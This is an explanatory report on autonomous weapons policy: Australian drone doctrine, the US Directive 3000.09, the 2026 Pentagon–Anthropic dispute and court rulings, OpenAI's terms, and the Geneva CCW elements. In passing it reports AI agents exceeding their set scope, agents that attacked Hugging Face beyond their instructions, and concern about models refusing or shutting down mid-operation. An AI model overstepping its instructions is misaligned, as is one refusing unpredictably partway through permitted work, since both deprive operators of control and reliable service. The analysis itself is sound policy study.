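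Keeping quiet about whether a drone is armed can also be a deliberate part of deterrence. At a ceremony in 2022, an Australian officer said that adversaries would need to assume every drone could have lethal effects, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. The minister similarly wants an enemy who sees a Ghost Bat to be unsure whether it is gathering information or ready to fight. This uncertainty may discourage an attack, but it also gives the enemy a reason to destroy unarmed drones in a crisis, in case they are armed, and to treat a lost one as a threat.

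### What governments promise about the human role

An Australian air vice-marshal told a parliamentary inquiry that the Ghost Bat is "semi-autonomous" and that "we always have a person in control of it", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*. This describes one aircraft as the air force operates it now. Vine's concept would allow looser control, with commanders choosing how closely to control a machine according to its mission and the acceptable risk. In the loosest arrangement, called "human starts the loop", a person sets the start and end conditions and the machine runs without further supervision, within an ethical framework and Australia's legal obligations. Vine also expects that Australia will have to acquire machines for lethal roles as its adversaries do.

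The two positions are compatible, since a military can require a person for one aircraft and not for another system. A Ghost Shark on a long patrol would fit Vine's loosest category unless the navy required a call before each attack.

The U.S. Air Force's promise is firmer than Australian doctrine because it covers every weapon release from the service's new drones, but it applies only to that programme.

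Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase does not specify what form this takes. A person could approve each attack by an aircraft, for example, but set careful limits on a submarine before launch. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, urged the British government to bring its definition of an autonomous system closer to those of the United States and the ICRC. He also warned that calling a weapon less than "fully autonomous" can hide a gradual loss of human control as software takes over more of its functions.

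The American, Australian and British statements apply to aircraft and submarines that someone might build, but China proposed a much narrower definition in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. The paper listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons, including the absence of human control throughout the task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, and the ability to learn and expand its own functions. A Fury with a working abort command would fall outside that definition, as would a submarine whose software stays fixed, even if nobody could reach it for a month. China could therefore support a ban on weapons that meet its definition and still build most of the systems that worry the ICRC.

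These comparisons often include a claim that Russia aims to make 30% of its combat power robotic by 2030. To rely on the figure, a reader would need the Russian document that set the target and a definition of "combat power", which could mean vehicles, firepower or units. Common versions of the claim also count remotely controlled machines, so even a genuine plan would not show how many Russian weapons would choose their own targets.

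## The United States directive and the dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. Air Force says that a person will approve every weapon release from its new drones, but no general American rule requires this. The Department of Defense sets out its general rules in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The department can rewrite this policy without an act of Congress, and President Trump ordered it to do so in June 2026. Also in 2026, the department, which his administration calls the Department of War, blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use the AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

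### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use of force. The department doesn't define "appropriate". In 2016, according to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department had missed a chance to clarify the phrase when it revised the original 2012 directive. Some flexibility is reasonable, since one fixed level would hardly suit both a warship's last-resort defensive gun and a submarine on patrol. But that flexibility makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular weapon falls short.

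People can exercise this judgment entirely before launch. The directive sets rules for approving weapons that select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", and those rules would be unnecessary if a person had to approve every attack.

A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time frame, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator. "Intentions" covers more than the weapon's settings. The munition that destroyed a captured radar kept to every setting, but its commander did not intend that strike. However, a weapon can stop only if it can detect the problem, and neither the munition that drifted over a border nor the submarine that missed the ceasefire could do that.

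The department asks for "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave as expected, not certainty. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and gives no number for either phrase. A number would show how demanding the standard is. Suppose that testers want to be 95% confident that a weapon picks a wrong target in fewer than a fraction $p$ of its encounters. If they see no mistakes at all, the number of independent trials they need is

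$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that a system picks a wrong target no more than once in a thousand encounters, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Few programmes could afford so many live trials, so testers would have to rely heavily on simulation.

The directive requires realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts, and a search for unanticipated behaviour. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Quick reprogramming helps when a weapon misbehaves, but every change makes the earlier trials weaker evidence about the new version. After a change, the directive requires new tests to check that critical safety features still work.

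### Which weapons need senior approval

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that trained operators can understand the controls, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the weapon's software, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

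Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act as autonomous ones;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment, not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
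- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

These weapons must still pass tests and allow for human judgment. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably fit the second exemption, even though Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption makes some sense because the crew is close by and incoming missiles leave little time to react, but an aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot aboard.

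The department's deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive puts no time limit on the waiver. The separate testing requirements still apply.

The directive does not cover mines, so none of these reviews would apply to a mine laid by an uncrewed submarine, although other American rules do.

Commanders need specific approval before switching an approved semi-autonomous weapon to autonomous use. This limits the danger that a new order could quietly turn a drone like the Altius from one kind of weapon into another. However, the first exemption depends on what the department intends, not on what the machine can do. A drone that could carry out a whole attack alone is therefore exempt from the review if the department intends a person to approve each target.

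According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The text alone doesn't establish this, because it provides a way to approve such weapons. Just Security also acknowledges that the department has not directly stated that it isn't using them.

### The update due in September 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it.

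The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but Trump also required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A submarine that nobody can reach for three days isn't controllable in that sense while it is submerged. If officials applied the definition literally, the updated directive would be stricter than the present one for the weapons planned for the 2030s, but they may well apply it more loosely.

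In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, without announcing it, and the revision suggests a looser approach. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The chapter says the speed of war and rivals' progress might require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any.

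A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This describes current practice, so it can be true without contradicting the doctrine, which is about the future. The department could change that practice without breaking its own directive.

The department is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. The milestones Vincent lists cover robotics careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but none is specifically about when a weapon may attack without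 a person's approval.

### Deveraux's case for rules on use

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Brennan Deveraux (2026) argues that the directive explains how to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little help in deciding when, where and how to use one. The text largely supports his argument. It requires commanders to act with "appropriate care", obey the law of war and use the weapon as its testers and reviewers intended, but leaves the detail to training and doctrine that the armed services have to write.

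He proposes four headings for the missing rules:

1. Certification would ensure that the people who plan for and use these weapons have trained on them. They would earn a formal qualification, and one organisation, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would be in charge of the subject.
2. Authority would settle who may order a launch and what they must do first. Deveraux would treat the decision like the release of other destructive munitions. In his view, a legal plan by a trained staff already satisfies the requirement for appropriate judgment.
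3. Restrictions would limit targets and situations. He prefers a checklist for each mission to sweeping bans.
4. Accountability would oblige units to report and investigate unintended attacks and share what they learn, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

### Ten tanks that have scattered

Just Security's example of scattered tanks is a good test of these headings. Suppose scouts saw ten enemy tanks 20 minutes ago, and a brigade's loitering munitions need ten minutes to reach that spot. By the time the munitions arrive, tanks moving across country at 20 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km of where they were seen, an area of 314 square kilometres. The brigade wants to launch ten munitions and expects jamming to cut its radio link.

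The staff must first decide whether the munitions are semi-autonomous or autonomous in this use. If the tanks still count as "a particular formation", the munitions are semi-autonomous and need no senior review. But the software can identify a tank but not its formation, so in practice it would attack any tank in the circle. The safer reading is that the use is autonomous and needs senior approval.

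Under certification, the planners should know the munition's weaknesses. A planner who has read only the sales brochure may not ask whether it confuses tanks with armoured recovery vehicles, or whether a nearby allied unit drives the same model of vehicle as the enemy.

The level at which an attack is approved affects its risk as well as its speed. If the brigade has to ask a distant headquarters and the answer takes half an hour, the tanks could be 20 km away when the munitions arrive. The munitions would then have to search an area four times as large, with roughly four times as many other vehicles in it. Deveraux's warning against holding the decision at too high a level is therefore sound here, provided the brigade's staff are competent to make it.

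The staff might exclude a village and the ally's sector from the circle, limit the search to 15 minutes, and set any munition that finds no target to destroy itself. These restrictions would reduce the chance of a mistake, but they would not help if false navigation signals shifted the whole circle 10 km to the east.

Suppose an allied tank crew takes a wrong turn into the circle and a munition kills them. This is an error within parameters. Deveraux would require a report and an investigation, but the munition has destroyed itself, and jamming kept it from sending anything back. The investigators have only the mission plan and some wreckage. To learn what the munition detected, they would need a recorder that survives the explosion or a picture sent by a relay that still worked. Only the weapon's designers could have provided either, so rules on use still depend on choices made during development.

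The database has a similar weakness. An aircraft's owner notices when it crashes, but if a munition hits a farmer's tractor far behind enemy lines, the brigade that launched it may count the tractor as one of the ten tanks. Reports from the launching units would then make the weapon look more accurate in the database than it is.

### Whether design and tasking amount to control

Deveraux goes further than these proposals require. He writes that "human beings are always in control" of autonomous weapons because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He cites Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who has advised on AI ethics, for the point that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop.

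The objection is that designing and starting something differs from controlling it. A forester who plans a controlled burn chooses the place, day and weather, but loses control of the fire if the wind turns and it jumps the firebreak. The forester is still responsible for it. If design and tasking were enough for control, a munition that drifted over a border would still be under control, and no accident could count as a loss of control. Because this definition would fit every launch, it would not help a commander tell a good launch from a reckless one.

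Deveraux can reply that focusing on the last seconds of an attack also misleads people. The Patriot crews were present for those seconds but couldn't use them well, and earlier decisions about training and operating mode did much to determine what happened. He is right about that, but it shows only that preparation matters, not that it is the same as control. Unlike Deveraux's argument, Wood's related one requires narrow limits and predictable behaviour, and a launch can fail to meet those conditions.

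The four headings would still apply without the word "always". Someone who thinks a munition out of contact is uncontrolled has even more reason to want a trained staff, a checklist and a compulsory investigation.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so its rules are less clear when AI helps to plan an attack instead of steering the weapon. One example is "agentic warfare", which the company Scale AI promotes, according to Just Security. It uses AI agents to analyse information, draw up possible actions and carry out several steps. General models such as Claude can do this kind of work, and people could also build them into a weapon.

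### How the dispute with Anthropic began

The Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over work worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these terms and the dates below from the appeals court's opinion.

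- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic learned of this by email the next day.
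- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

Trump also told the rest of the government to stop doing business with Anthropic. He and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic denied this, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

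The two sides may have meant different weapons. In his public statement on 26 February, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely. The Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons also includes those that an operator can override. It is unclear whether a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" would cover a missile defence system with a crew watching it, and an officer whose plans depend on the model would need to know.

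### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws at once, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
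| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

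The Washington court asked a narrower question, whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable under the 2018 law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the government's evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that one possible operation would breach its terms. The majority thought this was enough. It did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, because it held that the 2018 law doesn't require one.

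The appeals court also rejected the claim of retaliation. Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?* reports that the majority held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the 2018 law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva.

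Together, the two rulings left Claude barred from use within the Defense Department, but civilian agencies and contractors could keep using it for other work. Neither ruling settles whether Claude could safely choose targets or whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The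 government told the court on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

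### Who decides what is lawful

The government's main argument is that Anthropic has no authority to set rules for the military. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the law, and commanders answer for what they do under it, but nobody elected Anthropic. After the September ruling, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". If every supplier could add its own rules of war, a commander using software from five companies might have to follow five sets of rules.

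It also has the practical argument that a commander who builds a plan around a model has to know the model will work when the plan is carried out. The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

This worry is reasonable, but it conflates contract limits with refusals by the model. If a contract forbids a use, the commander knows in advance to find another tool, whereas a model might refuse an instruction halfway through an operation without warning. The refusals at one agency suggest that this second problem is real. However, they did not involve a weapon, and they don't show that Anthropic would switch Claude off in battle.

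"All lawful uses" also restricts the department less than it seems to. American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons as a class, and the directive is the department's own policy. The phrase therefore leaves most decisions about when such a weapon may fire to the department. The government would answer that the department should make those decisions, and that the law of war, legal reviews and testing still apply.

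### How reliable a supplier says its model is

Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei wrote in his February statement that they might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems at the time were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable.

There is some evidence for this claim about facts. In 2026, general AI agents have repeatedly gone outside the scope people set for them, including in tests by their own developers. A supplier also knows things about its model's failures that a customer may not. Under the directive, the department that wants a weapon also decides whether the tests are good enough.

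But reliability depends on the task. A model that can't be trusted to run a ten-day search for trucks might reliably tell one class of warship from another in clear weather. Anthropic's ban covered a whole category of use, regardless of how well the model performed in tests of a particular task. The company also doesn't plan the missions, so it can't judge whether a careful officer or a cruder weapon would take its model's place.

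The government can be right that it should make the decision while Anthropic is right that the model isn't ready, because who has authority over a weapon is a separate question from how accurate the weapon is. A contract could have tied the ban to evidence, for example by lifting it for a given task once the model had passed trials that both sides accepted. That would have left the department in charge of missions and given Anthropic's warning some effect.

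The designation went well beyond declining to buy Anthropic's products, because it also required contractors to remove them from certain systems and deliverables for the department. This penalty may deter other suppliers from reporting weaknesses in their models if the report comes with a restriction on use. The government's best reply is that it needs to know when something deep in its supply chain depends on a restricted model, because a commander might not discover the dependence until too late.

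### What other suppliers accept

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. The company said the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, not on equipment in the field.

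The first of these limits adds little to the directive, because the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The limit would also weaken if the department weakened its policy, although OpenAI said that the contract holds the department to the standards in force when the two signed it. The restriction to the cloud is more concrete, because a munition that loses its link can't use a model in a distant data centre. But the restriction wouldn't prevent the department from using the model to help choose targets before launch.

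Trump's June memorandum limits the terms that future suppliers can ask for. Officials must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring read this as an order to drop suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their products.

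The part of the policy that deals with undisclosed model changes should make weapons safer. If a supplier changed a model after testing without telling anyone, the test results would no longer apply to the weapon in the field. The ban on preventing use is more troubling. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault could not stop the software. It could only warn the department and rely on officials to act in time.

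### Whether officers trust these weapons

Officers would have to order these launches, but few researchers have surveyed them about it. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer and scholar, surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. He reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that officers could support the adoption of AI-enabled weapons without trusting them, which he called a "trust paradox".

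An officer may distrust a weapon and still want it, because an enemy will have one or because the alternative is to send a crew. But his respondents were a select group judging hypothetical weapons, so their answers can't be used to estimate what share of the whole officer corps would agree or to predict what officers would do in war.

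## The Geneva text on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 covers only US weapons, and the US government can rewrite it. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have spent more than a decade in Geneva looking for rules they could all accept. On 4 September 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts adopted a non-binding set of "elements" for a future agreement. In the elements, states describe which weapons they mean, confirm that the law of war applies to them, and require "control and human judgment" over their use.

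### From the December draft to the September report

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. At the review conference of December 2021, most states wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. In 2023 the member states gave the experts the more modest task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty or something weaker.

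The group, known as the GGE on LAWS, met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), records only provisional agreement, on the understanding that nothing was settled until everything was. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists later drafts from June, July and 3 September, and the final report, among the group's documents.

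Delegates changed the text until the last night. The chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and they finished in the early hours of 5 September. The United Nations publishes transcripts of these meetings, but speech-recognition software produces them, so they contain errors and are not official records.

### Which weapons the text describes

The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets. It also counted if it was used only to destroy objects, so the word "lethal" did little to narrow the definition.

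The adopted paragraph keeps this approach and is based on what a system "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record before the adoption that the group understood this phrase to apply regardless of a weapon's main function or the purpose its designers had in mind.

Under the American directive, by contrast, a drone like the Altius can be exempt from senior review because of how the Pentagon intends to use it. If the drone can carry out a whole attack alone, the Geneva description would cover it whenever anyone used it. The description would probably also cover a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode, because the battery has an automatic mode too. This breadth makes it harder for a government to avoid future rules by relabelling a weapon, but it also gives governments that have used such weapons for decades a reason to ask for exceptions. The Geneva paragraph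 leaves room for later changes.

The chair also explained an exclusion for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". He had proposed the word "specific" late, and Nigeria supported it. He said the phrase means a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If they give the system only a class of targets and it determines which objects in that class to attack, it remains an autonomous weapon.

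Harpy is an easy case, because the munition selects the individual radar to attack after its crew has chosen the type. The case of the brigade's ten scattered tanks is harder. On the chair's reading, the munitions seem to fall under the description whatever the commander wrote in the order, because they cannot recognise the formation. The chair's explanation is useful because the American directive leaves this case unclear. It is not part of the paragraph, although no delegation objected when he invited comments.

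### Limits on targets, time, area and the number of attacks

The December draft listed five measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. The first was a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations. This makes it easier to identify someone responsible for a strike, but it cannot guarantee that the person thought about the strike, because an analyst who defers to targeting software could sign the same assessment.

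The second measure required the people responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it could make on its own. These limits mainly reduce errors within parameters but don't eliminate them. The brigade had set all four limits and still destroyed a captured radar. The limits also do little against a departure, because a weapon that can't determine its position can't keep to an area.

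The draft contained no figures, and the ICRC pointed out in the final week that its measures set no maximum area or duration, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The brigade's ninety-minute search and a ten-day search of an area 100 times as large could therefore both comply, as long as someone had set a limit and judged the effects.

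By then the chair's text no longer mentioned the number of attacks. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it back, and the ICRC rejected the view that it was redundant in a text that already limited the scale of an operation. The earlier example of the searching missile supports the ICRC. Suppose that an aircraft with several missiles makes the same search, and let $m$ be the number of objects it is expected to accept wrongly. If it may attack as often as it likes, it makes $m$ wrong attacks on average. If it must stop after one attack, the average is at most

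$$1 - e^{-m}$$

The limit lowers the average only from $m = 0.16$ to 0.15 when the software works, but from $m = 1.6$ to 0.8 when it has the fault. A limit on attacks therefore matters most when something has gone wrong that the planners didn't know about. They could achieve the same reduction with a smaller area or a shorter search, but only if they suspected the fault.

Limits on time, area and target types were still in the text at that stage of the final week.

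### A weapon that changes its own mission

The third measure was that a system must not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. It addresses one way a system can depart from its limits, through learned behaviour. Without such a rule, a munition that had found no radar after ninety minutes might extend its own search or add a similar-looking radar to its target profile.

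The draft did not define "significantly". An engineer may consider five extra minutes trivial, but they may matter a great deal if a ceasefire begins in three minutes.

The measure also does not cover systems that break a limit without changing it. The munition that drifted over a border never altered its search area, because it computed that it was still inside. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond their instructions without needing to rewrite them. The measure would not have stopped the dogfighting programs of 2020 from attacking head-on either, because they had learned to do so before the contest began.

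A version from the final session was stricter. Human Rights Watch (2026) summarised it as ensuring that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters, and asked states to keep it.

A few hours before the adoption, Turkey put its reading on record. It said paragraph 36D, apparently this measure, did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". This matters in practice for Turkey because its industry makes loitering munitions such as the Kargu-2.

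The reading fits the wording, because a weapon that acts within its parameters has not changed them. But under this reading, the protection weakens as the parameters get broader. Suppose a commander authorises an uncrewed aircraft to defend itself, and it fires on a friendly Patriot battery whose radar has locked on to it, as the American pilot did in 2003. The aircraft would not have changed its parameters, and the attack would be an error within them.

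That night, states seem to have dropped the limits on a system's modification of its own mission parameters, the measure aimed most directly at learned behaviour. At a preparatory meeting the following week, France named these limits among the elements missing from the adopted report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### Deactivation, self-destruction and a perimeter

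Under the fourth measure, states should make sure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" and/or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A deactivation command lets someone respond to news, such as a ceasefire or refugees on a road, whereas a self-destruct mechanism responds only to conditions that its designers or crew set in advance.

The "and/or" means that a weapon could have one without the other. A submarine that disables itself after 100 hours underwater would satisfy the draft, but in the harbour example it would still launch its munitions at hour 78, two hours after the ceasefire began. A self-destruct rule can also fail if the navigation it depends on fails, as happened with the drifting munition. The draft also doesn't define "timely".

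In September, Human Rights Watch wanted states to retain measures including the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. France did not name that ability among the missing elements.

The fifth measure would have confined weapons to "a defined perimeter" and to "military objects". The perimeter overlaps with the second measure's limit on area, but engineers can enforce a fixed boundary precisely, for instance with a separate limiter like the one on the X-62A. The boundary addresses the danger of a weapon straying into a town or a neighbouring country. It doesn't help if the weapon miscalculates its position, and it doesn't protect civilians inside the boundary.

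The term "military objects" is looser than the ICRC's "military objectives by nature" because it could include a civilian truck borrowed by an army. By the final session, the chair's text no longer included this restriction on targets, and the ICRC again asked for its stricter wording.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum baseline and said all were required for every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional.

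The chair told the preparatory meeting that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and includes measures for doing so. Panama regretted that the report lacked some measures on applying judgement and control in practice. Part of the list therefore survived, but neither delegate went through it item by item. The American delegate spoke of measures that "can support" compliance with the law, which suggests that Canada's view prevailed over the ICRC's.

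### Why states argued over the order of three words

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the final session, the chair changed this to "control and human judgment", so "human" now modifies only "judgment".

Israel welcomed the change. It argued that the older phrase could lead people to think it required continuous control over a weapon in operation, whereas a person might exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain agreed with the new word order because human mechanisms are only some of the controls that keep a weapon within the law. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both words. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

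Ireland proposed a stricter requirement, that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this amounted to constant control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a crew has seconds to respond. Turkey also stated for the record that references to control and judgement do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

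The ICRC does not ask for constant control either. It told the meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Turkey's reading is therefore less radical than it may sound. Singapore is right about air defence, but its argument is weaker for a munition that searches for ninety minutes with a working link. States could have required that people be able to intervene wherever feasible, as the ICRC's treaty proposal does.

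### What else states removed

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | Paragraph deleted |
| Design and development | Must take the prohibitions and measures into account | References deleted |
| Ethics | "Due regard" within the chain of command | Reference deleted |
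| Modified weapons | States should review significant changes | Missing, according to France |

On 3 September, the chair deleted the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some states would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil, Belgium, Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and others regretted the deletion. A state that accepts the adopted text agrees not to use an unlawful autonomous weapon, but the text no longer includes a provision against making or transferring one.

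A version written after the December draft required weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, and those words disappeared too. The chair described a replacement requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This still implies some predictability, since an army that cannot predict its weapon can hardly claim to understand its effects. But understanding is much harder to measure than reliability, which testers can express as a failure rate.

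Human Rights Watch also says that the text now refers only to international humanitarian law, not to all international law. The chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could cover more. Panama had argued during the week that human rights law and customary law also apply in armed conflict, so the wording may matter later.

Parts of the text shrank, but the adopted report keeps the division between prohibited and regulated weapons, as well as human responsibility and accountability. In a United Nations transcript of 3 September, Norway called the last draft perhaps the only "landing zone" the group could realistically find and expected states to "debug" it later.

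### Where the main parties stand

Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to use the elements as the basis for negotiating a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW. It argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the questions still open after ten years of discussion.

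The United States drew the opposite conclusion from the same gaps. It praised the group's work on the characterisation and on human judgement, but said states needed more time to explain how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It asked for a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The gaps are real, and France also named the review of modified weapons. But lack of time only partly explains them, because the December draft already had a sentence on modified weapons that states could have kept.

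Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It says international humanitarian law already applies in full and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form of that control. Under that approach, Russia would judge for itself whether a drone such as the V2U is under sufficient control.

China welcomed the report and supports developing further rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to everyone. The day before the report's adoption, it had said some of its concerns were still unanswered. By joining the consensus, China accepted a much broader description of autonomous weapons than the one it proposed in 2018, which excluded any weapon a person could stop. This concession commits it to little, because the paragraph only describes weapons and states may still revise it. In 2021, Human Rights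 Watch listed China as supporting new law, but only to ban the use of these weapons.

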